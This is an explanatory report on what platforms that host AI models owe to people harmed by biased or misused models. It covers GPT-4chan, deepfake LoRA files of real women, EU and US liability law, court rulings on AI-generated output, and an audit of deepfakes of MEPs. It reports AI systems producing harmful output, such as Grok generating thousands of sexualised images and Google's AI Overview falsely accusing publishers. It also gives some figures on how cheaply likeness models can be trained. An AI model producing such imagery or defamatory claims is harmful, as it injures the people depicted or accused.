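# The duties of platforms that host AI models: bias and misuse in training and deployment

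## What model-hosting platforms do and where bias and misuse arise

A model-hosting platform is a service that stores, lists, runs or helps train AI models that other people have made. Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016, operates the largest. GitHub, where programmers share code of every kind, also hosts models, and Civitai specialises in models that generate images. Many of the models on these sites are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the learned parameters, or weights, and run or alter the model on their own computer. According to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), Hugging Face had over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces" in July 2026. Spaces are demos that let visitors try a model in the browser.

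Some of these models harm people, through bias or through misuse. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays groups, and it can be unintentional. Whether a given bias amounts to unlawful discrimination is a separate legal question. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, whether or not its maker wanted that. A single fake nude of a real person is enough to establish misuse, but people usually detect bias only by comparing many outputs across groups. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about how much a platform owes to the people harmed when it made neither the model nor the harmful output.

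### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face faced the problem early, and largely in public, with a language model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about the model in June 2022. He had made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. The data came from a published collection of over 130 million posts on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating model marketplaces*). Many users of that board express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views, and the model learned to write like them. Kilcher then ran bots on the same board, where they wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI.

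Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, having told the company about it some weeks earlier. Visitors could download it or type into a demo box on its page. People objected at once. In KCramer's thread *Decision to Post* on the model's page, a medical doctor and safety researcher asked for a registration system like those that guard patient data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. Kilcher asked for one example of a concrete harm that people could not do equally well with GPT-2 or GPT-J, which were both freely available.

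Clément Delangue, the chief executive, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model up, on the condition that the model card (the document published with a model to state its uses and limits) and the video carried clear warnings and that the demo box stayed off. He reasoned that researchers could learn what such training does to a model and could use the model to study a part of the web that already turns up in training data. One participant in the thread objected that the demo box produced only one message at a time, while anyone who downloaded the weights could generate thousands, as Kilcher had just demonstrated.

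The company next rushed out a "gating" feature, which made users request access, and then disabled downloads altogether. Kilcher asked in his thread *Conditions for availability* what it would take to restore downloads. Staff replied that they had decided to block the model indefinitely because they could find no licence or gate that would keep it to research use. By then, The Gradient reports, people had downloaded it over 1,400 times. Copies were already circulating on the Internet Archive and by torrent.

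### What a platform can see and stop

Platforms perform several functions that are easy to confuse, and what they know and can control differs with each. Hugging Face, for example, could switch off the demo for everyone but could do nothing about the 1,400 downloads.

A platform that stores a model has its files and whatever the uploader has written about them. Inspecting the weights reveals little about what the model will produce, and Gorwa and Veale point out that the host may not be able to see the training data either. The host can delete the files or restrict who gets them. On Hugging Face, an uploader may require people to accept a licence and provide contact details before downloading. Gorwa and Veale found that platforms did not verify those details, and suspected that the requirement was closer to "friction theatre" than to prevention. In 2023 Meta used a stricter version for its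 Llama 2 models, with a list of approved email addresses. Its earlier LLaMA model, meant only for researchers, had soon appeared on BitTorrent. Deleting a model or restricting access to it has no effect on copies already made.

Platforms use titles, tags and download counts to decide which models appear in search results and on the front page. Hugging Face, for example, gives every model a "trending score". A platform can also push a model down the rankings, hide it behind a login or leave it out of search. These measures work best when uploaders describe their models honestly. In 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and users re-uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploaders gave them names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so that a search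 for a celebrity's name found nothing. A website outside Hugging Face's control listed which person each file depicted.

A platform that runs a model has much more control over its use than one that only distributes the weights. Prompts and outputs pass through machines that the platform owns or rents, so it can keep records, refuse a prompt, check a picture before the user receives it, or shut the service down. A user who downloads the weights can delete a safety filter that comes with them. Civitai's image generator sent users' prompts to a company called OctoML, which produced the pictures on Amazon's servers. 404 Media found that OctoML executives knew what users were generating and said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". Hugging Face also runs models, both in Spaces and in a paid service for businesses and developers. In 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested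 how far the available controls are used on Spaces.

Some platforms also offer fine-tuning. Hugging Face's AutoTrain lets a customer upload a dataset and receive a trained model without writing any code, and Civitai lets users blend two models into a new one. A platform that does the training receives the data before the model exists, so it could refuse to train on a folder of photographs of one private person. The customer could then train the model at home, so refusal mostly stops people who lack the equipment or patience to do that. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that training a model of a specific person takes as few as 20 images, about 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which consumer machines can supply.

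Payment is the least discussed of these functions, although platforms learn the most from it about what people want. In 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer a virtual currency, bought with real money, for the best model of a given style or person. Most bounties for models of real people were for female celebrities and influencers, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one for a private person with no significant public presence online. Users state the purpose of a bounty before anyone builds the model, so the platform can easily refuse the request. By hosting the bounty, the platform also helps bring the model into existence, which is harder to claim of a site that only stores it.

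### From dataset to user

Most of the best-known models are derived from other models or have models derived from them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including one IBM language model with 146 recorded descendants over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning of another model and 16% to models given further general training. A harm that surfaces in an app may therefore have begun several owners earlier. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI releases with open weights, is a convenient example.

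Bias can begin in the training data. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned images gathered from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million human figures in it. Men, and people whom the classifier perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared alongside crime-related content more often than chance would predict. The researchers also counted how often each gender occurred with various categories in the captions. In a linear fit, these counts accounted for 60–70% of the gender bias in two models trained on the data, Stable Diffusion and CLIP, which matches pictures to text. This is a correlation, and machine labels are fallible. The gender labels used for it are more reliable than the race labels, because the classifier and the human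 annotators never confused male with female in the validation sample, while two annotators agreed only moderately with each other about race. Misuse can also start when someone collects the images. Gorwa and Veale cite a 2023 investigation that found pornographic models on Civitai whose makers had taken training pictures from Reddit communities without consent.

A company then trains the base model and releases it. Researchers, mostly those studying language models, have disagreed about how much of its bias survives later adaptation. The 2026 review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes "bias transfer" from a base model to its fine-tuned versions as a general tendency, yet many earlier experiments found little of it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) observe that those experiments mostly used an older and smaller kind of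 model, and measured bias one way before adaptation and another way after. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure both times. They gave the model sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and it had to choose which occupation the pronoun refers to. Bias is the difference between how often the model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. Across 40 occupations, bias before and after the researchers adapted the models with prompts correlated at 0.94 or higher.

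That number means only that the same occupations stayed skewed in the same direction. The skew can still shrink. In the largest Llama model tested, the average bias fell from about 22% to about 10% when the researchers phrased the task as a direct question. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions reduced bias somewhat but left the pattern in place. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), a correction learned on a base model also reduced stereotypes in its instruction-tuned version, which suggests that both carried the bias in the same form. Adaptation probably changes the strength of an inherited bias more readily than its pattern, at least when nobody is trying to remove it.

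Fine-tuning can add new bias to a model, as training on /pol/ posts did to GPT-J. Much of the misuse of image models also begins with fine-tuning. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which people can share as a separate file and attach to the base model. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models built to depict identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. In a sample of 2,000 they examined closely, 96% depicted women, and they found no sign that the women had consented.

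The people who do this fine-tuning often know little about the models they build on or how others will use the results. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 hobbyists who publish image models. The hobbyists broadly supported rules against explicit harms, but they had no clear way to check whether a model was safe and were unsure how to divide responsibility with the base model's makers and later users. They relied on their own judgement and feedback from their audience. Licence restrictions are also not reliably passed on to derived models. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive over successive generations of models, sometimes contrary to the parent model's terms.

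The last step in the chain is deployment, when a hobbyist may place the model in a Space or a company may build it into an app. Suppose an advertising agency uses the app to illustrate job notices. If the model draws engineers as men and cleaners as women, the agency spreads that bias to every applicant who sees the notices, though no one has misused the model. Another user may misuse the same model by giving it a photograph of a clothed colleague and asking for a nude. The result is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of a real person that are made or shared without that person's consent. A system that turns a clothed picture into a realistic nude or sexual one is called a nudification tool. The same model can be both biased and misused. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which image generators sexualised women more often than men, even when users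 did not want sexualised images.

EU law has names for some of the parties. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer, such as the advertising agency or an employer screening applicants, uses a system under its own authority. Under a separate body of law on online services, a host stores material at its users' request and is shielded from liability for that material on certain conditions, a protection known as a safe harbour.

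*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) illustrates the gap between these bodies of law. It divides the AI Act's supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (who build a model into a product) and deployers, but does not include platforms that only host models. Teichmann argues that duties should depend on, among other things, control over the model and the ability to foresee harm. By that standard, a platform would have a small share of the duties if it only stored weights and a much larger share if it ran the model. One company may also hold several roles at once, and the Act does not make clear how much fine-tuning turns a hobbyist into a provider.

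### Models as content and as tools

Gorwa and Veale examined Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai in 2023, and much of their survey is now out of date. Hugging Face then had about 300,000 model repositories, roughly a tenth of its present number, and Civitai still accepted models of celebrities. Their account of why models are hard to moderate holds up better, because it depends on the nature of models much more than on any one site's rules.

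Hosting a model can also mean hosting content, because generative models memorise some of their training data. Researchers test for this by entering the start of a passage from the data and checking whether the model continues it word for word. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Where memorised material is easy to extract, Gorwa and Veale see little reason to treat the model differently from a compressed file, and a site that hosts a zip archive of illegal images is hosting those images.

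Models also reconstruct things that their training data doesn't contain in that form, such as an artist's style, a person's voice saying words they never spoke, or a biography pieced together from scattered posts. Gorwa and Veale call this semantic reconstruction, and the law on it is much less settled. English law on indecent images of children already covers data that can be converted into such an image, and they think some generative models would qualify. For images of adults, they leave open when a model becomes legally equivalent to a picture it could produce. It might be as soon as the model is able to produce the picture, or only when someone publishes the model with a suitable prompt. A LoRA file made to reproduce a named woman's face is hard to classify because it contains no photograph of her.

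When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user objected that "a model is a tool" and compared it to a knife. Gorwa and Veale accept that description and suggest that a moderator could judge a model by its intended use, as stated in its title and model card; by actual misuse the platform knows about; or by its likely uses, given what it can do. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (liability without fault). Intended use is the easiest to check but also the easiest to disguise, as the files named "Test model" show. Evidence of actual misuse is mostly on other people's websites and computers. Judging likely use takes expertise and foresight, which small companies rarely have to spare.

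Each standard would have led to a different decision about GPT-4chan. Kilcher denied designing it to cause harm and offered it for research. The known misuse was Kilcher's own and had ended. Hugging Face based its decision on what other people might do with the weights.

A biased model fits neither description well. A model that ranks women's job applications lower may contain no illegal image or copied text, and the employer who installs it may be using it exactly as its maker intended. A moderator would see nothing wrong with the file itself, so the platform would have to learn of the problem from test results. The model card is the natural place for those results, but about a third of the models in Laufer and colleagues' dataset did not have one.

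## The view that platforms should act only when notified

Many open-source developers, digital-rights groups and platforms think a platform's duty begins when someone reports a particular model. The platform must then assess the report and, where necessary, remove the model, a procedure known as notice and action. Hugging Face, for example, blocked GPT-4chan after people complained about it. EU law has applied roughly this rule to web hosts since 2000, and American law requires even less of them.

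### The argument for waiting

People who hold this view start by asking who did the harm. In *Does Section 230 Protect AI?*, Brown (2026) defends the American law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, and writes, "If I defame someone on Facebook, I'm responsible—not Meta." Applied to models, this principle makes the person who asks for a fake nude responsible, and perhaps also the person who trained a model to produce it, but not the repository, which chose neither the training data nor the prompt.

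Most models also have lawful uses. Gorwa and Veale point out that tools like GPT-4chan could be used for research on detecting toxic speech or for harassment campaigns, and the file is the same in both cases. Programming has long had the same problem. GitHub hosts code that exploits security flaws because defenders need it to test their own systems, but it steps in when someone uses the site to support an actual attack.

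Digital-rights groups worry that a host that has to judge files in advance will delete many lawful ones, because it pays damages for every harmful file it misses and nothing for the lawful files it deletes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, helped to launch the Manila Principles of 2015, which go further than notice and action by allowing the law to compel a host to remove material only through a court order.

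Platforms add that heavy duties favour the largest firms, which can afford moderators and lawyers. When GPT-4chan appeared, Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case and no moderation department like those of the social networks. In 2023 Hugging Face, GitHub and several open-source groups asked EU lawmakers to make clear that sharing a component in a public repository does not by itself trigger the AI Act's duties. Brown, writing in Reason, expects some smaller companies to judge the legal risks too great if Congress denies generative AI all protection, as two senators proposed in 2023. The argument still holds for a hobby site with a handful of staff, but it is less convincing than it used to be for the biggest hosts. Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018, and Hugging Face is much larger than it was when GPT-4chan appeared.

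### How model makers see the rules

The interviews by Kang and colleagues offer some evidence on whether strict rules burden lawful work. The researchers showed 19 American makers of image models a guideline, based on Civitai's safety practices, that barred models of minors and of real people, among others, and asked how they would work under it. Twelve agreed that platforms must ban models capable of serious harm, while seven objected to strict rules.

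One man, who trains models on pictures of footballers to make memes for fans, accepted restrictions on sensitive matters as "keeping things sane" but thought that a ban on models of real people would be unfair to makers like him. Those who objected did not generally want to publish harmful models, but they felt unable to guarantee that their own were harmless. After release, they learned how people used their models only if somebody told them, so they depended on reports much as platforms do. A maker of realistic portraits promised to avoid harmful training data and write clear documentation, but said that "users should be responsible how they use it". Five makers wanted guidelines that apply equally to everyone, and participants complained that current policies are too vague for them to know which training images they may use.

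Other answers support stricter rules. One woman found harmful models while blending other people's work and now tests files before building on them. When platforms wait for reports, whoever uses a file next has to do this checking. Another maker remarked that "ethics are boring" and attributed the supply of sexually offensive models to audience demand.

A study of nineteen volunteers cannot show how common these opinions are, and the researchers had noticed in pilot interviews that people tended to present themselves as responsible. The study documents a fear that rules will restrict lawful work, but it did not measure how much lawful work platforms remove.

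### The European safe harbour

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the liability and duties of hosts, online platforms and search engines, adopts this view in two articles. Under Article 6, a host that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it as long as the host does not actually know that the information is illegal. Once the host knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the information or disable access to it. In a claim for damages, the host also loses protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

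Protection under Article 6 depends on what the host knows, however it found out. Kilcher had told Hugging Face about GPT-4chan weeks before anyone complained. If the model had been plainly illegal, the time Hugging Face had to act to keep its protection could have started with his message. A host that loses the protection is liable only if the victim proves a claim under national law. A court can also order a host to end or prevent an infringement even while Article 6 protects it from damages.

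Article 8 of the DSA forbids member states to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity. Hosts may still do so voluntarily, and under Article 7 they do not lose their protection from liability merely because they searched in good faith. The DSA's further duties, on reporting tools and on the risks of very large platforms, do not change these rules.

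### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the American counterpart, protects hosts regardless of what they know. Under it, no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In 1997 a federal appeals court applied this rule to reject a claim against AOL by a man who had repeatedly complained to the company about false posts concerning him, and courts have mostly followed that decision since. In most civil cases, an American host can therefore ignore a notice without becoming liable. A separate clause protects hosts that remove objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 does not protect hosts from federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

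Defenders of Section 230 value it for ending lawsuits early as much as for protecting platforms from liability. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that its real benefit was to get "bogus cases tossed at the earliest moment", before legal costs mount up. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give immunity from being sued. Masnick calls this "a huge deal", and it may well be for a small platform, which can run out of money defending a case it would eventually have won.

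### One report under both laws

Suppose that a user uploads a LoRA file trained on photographs of a schoolteacher, and that the teacher finds it and reports it.

In the EU, Article 6 protects the platform from liability until the report arrives, unless it already knew what the file was for. No member state may require it to scan every upload for the teacher's face. A report gives the platform knowledge if a diligent platform could recognise from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the file is illegal. This is easy to recognise when the model's page carries her name and a row of sample nudes. If the uploader has called the file "Test model" and shown no samples, she has to explain how she knows that it reproduces her face, and why it is unlawful when nobody has yet published a picture made with it. She might rely on data protection law, because the uploader used her photographs,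 or on national laws that give people rights in their own image.

A cautious host would remove the file at this point, since it loses almost nothing by deleting one LoRA. If it refuses and a court later finds that the file was illegal and the notice adequate, Article 6 no longer protects the host, and the teacher can seek damages from it as well as from the uploader.

In the United States, the same report barely affects the platform's legal position. The teacher can sue the uploader if she can identify them. Section 230 would normally defeat a suit against the platform, because the suit would treat the platform as the publisher of a file that someone else supplied. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires sites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but Congress wrote it with pictures and videos in mind, and it does not clearly cover model files. The platform can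 still delete the file under its own rules.

Under either system, someone may upload the file again under another name. The teacher will then probably have to find and report it again, though a European court can order a host to remove identical copies.

### Whether a model file is content

Both laws protect hosts of "information". A weights file is information in the plain sense of data supplied by a user, and Gorwa and Veale describe model marketplaces as a new form of user-generated content platform. But they wrote in 2024 that neither platform law nor AI law adequately covered such sites. Deciding when a weights file becomes illegal is harder than deciding whether it is information. The DSA's definition covers information that breaks the law in itself or "in relation to an activity", which might reach a harmless-looking file that people use to make illegal pictures. But a reading that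 broad would also cover Stable Diffusion, and few people think every copy of it is illegal content.

Calling a model a tool can weaken the free-speech case for hosting it, because American law protects speech much more strongly than tools. In July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop a Minnesota law against nudification tools, arguing that it infringed free speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) replies that a company whose tool helps other people to speak has no free-speech interest of its own, and that the law regulates conduct, namely "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature". The state cited a 2026 appeals ruling on computer code for 3D-printed guns, in which the plaintiff had not alleged that the code was expressive.

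In September a federal judge let Minnesota enforce the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not shown immediate and irreparable harm, and that he did not decide the free-speech question. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex". Another federal judge had already found, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, that Character.AI and Google had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025).

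Both companies in these disputes were defending services that generate output, so neither case settles the position of a repository, though a repository faces a similar dilemma. If it tries to avoid responsibility for what its models contain by describing the models as tools, it gives up part of the argument that removing them is censorship.

### When the platform runs the model

A demo page or an image generator produces new output for each visitor. Before Hugging Face switched off the GPT-4chan demo, a graduate student tried it four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a single racist slur, and another, to a sentence about climate change, was a conspiracy theory about Jews. The student had not asked for either reply, Kilcher had not written them, and the demo ran in Hugging Face's own cloud environment, so it is hard to say that Hugging Face was merely storing those words for someone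 else.

Courts have begun to address this question, so far in cases about search engines and advertisements. The Munich Regional Court gave the fullest answer on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had searched Google for their own name with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary shown with search results, began with "Yes" and described dishonest practices. It had confused the publishers with other firms. The court granted an interim injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

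German law distinguishes someone who causes an infringement directly from someone who contributes to it indirectly. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that courts have long put ordinary search engines in the indirect category, where they have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google argued that it belonged in that category too. The court disagreed because the overview answered the question in its own words and headings, and above all because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the suspect firms. Google alone controlled the system and its algorithms, and it could have checked the summary against its sources without contacting anyone.

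Google replied that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a person who makes a false statement remains responsible for it even if readers could disprove it. It also did not accept that search engines need this protection to function, since people can navigate the web without AI summaries. Finally, it found that requiring Google to respond only to obvious violations would leave a gap in the law, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. The court therefore refused Google the protection of DSA Article 6 and the notice-and-takedown rule for search engines. It acknowledged that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained and Google had still not checked.

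The Munich decision is an interim ruling from a court of first instance. Google dismissed the case as one of "specific and narrow errors" and said it would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. A few days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court had taken the opposite view in a trademark and competition case. A perfume company objected that Google's AI Overview named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the judges found Google had no "decisive influence" over the answers.

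The two rulings may conflict less than they appear to, because the Berlin overview had apparently summarised other websites with reasonable accuracy, while the Munich one made accusations that no website contained. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, may settle the matter in an appeal from another case, which a court in Hamm decided in May 2026.

The Munich reasoning applies only partly to platforms that host models. Like the accusation against the publishers, a fake nude does not exist until the AI generates it, so the victim has no earlier publisher to pursue. But Google had introduced its own AI and controlled its algorithms, whereas the creator of a Hugging Face Space usually chooses the model and writes the program around it. Hugging Face could therefore argue that it supplies only the computing power. Civitai would have a harder time making that argument about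 a generator it offered under its own name.

American courts ask whether the company helped to create the harmful material. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, compares two rulings on fraudulent share promotions on Facebook, which one California judge issued on the same day in March 2026. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, they alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and generated images. The judge accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta" and refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, because federal securities law barred their state-law claims.

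When a chatbot produces a false statement that existed nowhere before, Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects the company's defense that its model only remixes what other people wrote. This is close to the Munich court's reasoning. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds courts increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230's protection to generative AI on early motions to dismiss. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) advises platforms to keep hosting separate from generating. It also cites a 2024 ruling in which a platform kept its protection after using generative AI to moderate posts, so a host that screens uploads with AI does not obviously risk losing its own.

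Companies that run models have tried to hold users responsible in practice. In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexual abuse images of children. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the first such case and that xAI was also defending suits that blamed the company.

### Harm before notice

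Critics of the notice rule object that it takes effect too late and relies on victims to find and report the material. Copies of GPT-4chan were already circulating when Hugging Face disabled downloads. Much of the damage from fake nudes is done once classmates or colleagues have seen the first picture. A model can also do more damage than one image, since someone can connect it to an automated system and produce pictures indefinitely. And victims can report only the files they find, which are harder to spot when uploaders disguise them.

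The Munich case shows how much work a report can take, even for a company with lawyers. On 2 February 2026 the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google and also emailed their complaint. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A teenager reporting a fake nude would be unlikely to have a lawyer to keep pressing.

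Defenders of the rule reply that a slow procedure should be made faster, with deadlines and staff who answer. They add that the uploader remains liable, that hosts may screen voluntarily under both European and American law, and that a banned file often reappears on another site. They also doubt that screening would catch the right files. The footballer memes and a model built for abuse both depict real people without their permission, so a filter that looks only for unauthorized depictions would remove both.

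This reply is persuasive for a general-purpose model, or for a file whose uploader has hidden its purpose, because the host had no reasonable way to know about the misuse. It is much weaker when the model's page advertises nudes of a named woman, because the host could learn that by reading the page. A duty to read such pages would be far narrower than the general monitoring that Article 8 forbids. The reply is weaker still when the platform generated the picture or took payment for a bounty on the person's likeness.

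Notice works badly for bias, for a different reason. A woman rejected for a job because a model ranked her application too low usually doesn't know which model it was or where the employer got it. Even if she traced it to Hugging Face, one rejection would not show that the model treats women differently. Two of the makers Kang and colleagues interviewed wanted platforms to make creators responsible for reducing harmful portrayals of groups. They mentioned anime training sets that exaggerate women's breasts and hips. Such a rule would apply when someone trains or uploads a model, before anyone has reason to complain.

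## The view that platforms should prevent foreseeable misuse

Campaigners against sexual deepfakes, along with some AI researchers and legislators, think platforms should have a duty to prevent, which means safeguarding against foreseeable harm before anyone reports it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face amplify foreseeable harm when they do not look for and remove models designed to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They do not draft a law, but they make most of the argument for one.

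The argument has four premises: platforms can foresee the harm, removing a file afterwards does not undo the harm, platforms can prevent the harm more easily than victims can, and platforms profit from the traffic. Most of these premises are more convincing for a platform that runs a model than for one that only stores it.

### Testing the premises

Image generators provide the best evidence that platforms can foresee the harm. Within months of Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, online communities had formed to make sexual images of people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues think the same is happening with video. They counted search results for ten families of open-weight video models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's files. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the sexual results and 41% of the others. The sexual results include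 lawful pornography, so the researchers treat them only as a rough guide to non-consensual imagery.

Platforms ban child abuse images in their own rules, so it is hard for them to claim that they didn't expect users to make them. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that in German criminal law, such a ban can be evidence that the company foresaw this misuse.

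A platform can know that people will misuse some of its models without knowing which ones. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words such as "undress", "teen" and "petite" and found over 29,000 models. They acknowledge that such a word in a title does not prove what a model is for. And if foreseeable misuse were reason enough to condemn a general-purpose model like Wan, it would be reason enough to condemn nearly every capable video generator. A platform that runs the model is better placed to identify misuse, because it receives the prompt and the photograph before the harm happens.

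Removing a model is least effective once people have copied it. The archive that Kamachee and colleagues searched, for example, exists to get round Civitai's moderation. A platform that only stores models therefore has the most influence when a new file first arrives, and much less when it refuses another copy of an old one. A platform that runs a model can stop it from producing more pictures on the platform's machines at any time, though users will still have the pictures they saved. Search results can also remain after a site is gone. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) found 47 records from one deepfake site on Google more than a month after the authorities had seized it. These dead links still connect women's names with deepfakes, though they do less damage than pictures that people can still view.

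The premise about cost matters most because it explains why the duty should fall on platforms in particular. Legal economists call the party that can prevent a harm for the least money the "cheapest cost avoider". A victim has to learn that a file exists, find it and persuade a stranger to delete it. New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* examined 100 documented cases of fake intimate images of public officials in 14 countries, and suggests that there are more cases than these. A platform has the file, its page and the uploader's account in one place. One company's decision can also have a large effect. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that MrDeepFakes, a deepfake pornography site with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off.

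However, even if a platform can prevent misuse more easily than the victim, another party may be able to do so more easily still. A developer can filter pornography out of the training data, which a host cannot do. For a base model from Alibaba or Stability AI, the developer is probably the better target for a regulator. For a LoRA file from an anonymous hobbyist, the host may be the only party that a regulator can reach. A company that runs the model itself has the most control, but it may not use that control. In January 2026 Grok, which xAI runs itself, produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour, according to an analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

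The premise about profit is weak for a repository such as Hugging Face, which probably earns very little from a celebrity LoRA that somebody downloads for free. It is stronger for Civitai, which sold the currency that users spent on bounties. By Civitai's own count, users trained 446,000 LoRA files on the site in 2024. But the argument doesn't really need this premise, since a charity that could prevent abuse cheaply would have the same reason to do it. Profit is more relevant to who should pay for prevention, and many companies besides model platforms profit. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification sites by the publication Indicator, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided sign-in for 53.

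### Agora Digital's audit of the European Parliament

In October 2026 the Berlin think tank Agora Digital published evidence that European law acts too late. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive candid photographs of women in public life. Between 26 and 30 September they ran the names through ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 of the sites, and sorted the results by type. They did not download any images.

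They count 50 members as affected, 46 of them women, which is about one in six of the women in the Parliament. That total covers very different situations, and some members fall into more than one category:

- For eight members, all women, the researchers found manipulated sexual images that were live at the time.
- For 22, they found "gateway" pages, which place a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification app.
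- For 11, they found an active page under the member's name, raw material for a fake, or a request for one in a forum.
- For 37, Google still listed a result, but the content had gone or had perhaps never existed, since some sites use politicians' names merely to attract searches.
- For 26, results survived from domains that had already been taken down.

Live fakes are therefore both the rarest and the worst kind of exposure, affecting roughly one in 35 of the women. A gateway page is also serious because it offers any visitor both a photograph and the tool to undress the woman in it. An old listing that leads to no content may be little more than spam. The total could also be too low, because the method finds only pages that Google has indexed and misses pictures that people make at home and share privately.

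The audit did not trace which models made the pictures. The 200 sites are small, and many are registered or hosted outside the EU. The findings therefore support the premise about removal much better than they support any claim about Hugging Face or Civitai. In an earlier audit of 5,872 members of national parliaments, Shultz found 138 women and nine men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Countries with laws against deepfakes did not have lower exposure, which Shultz attributes to weak enforcement. However, some of those laws are very recent, and national laws have limited reach over foreign sites. After that audit, 119 members of the European Parliament pressed for stricter measures, according to Rochel (2026) in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*.

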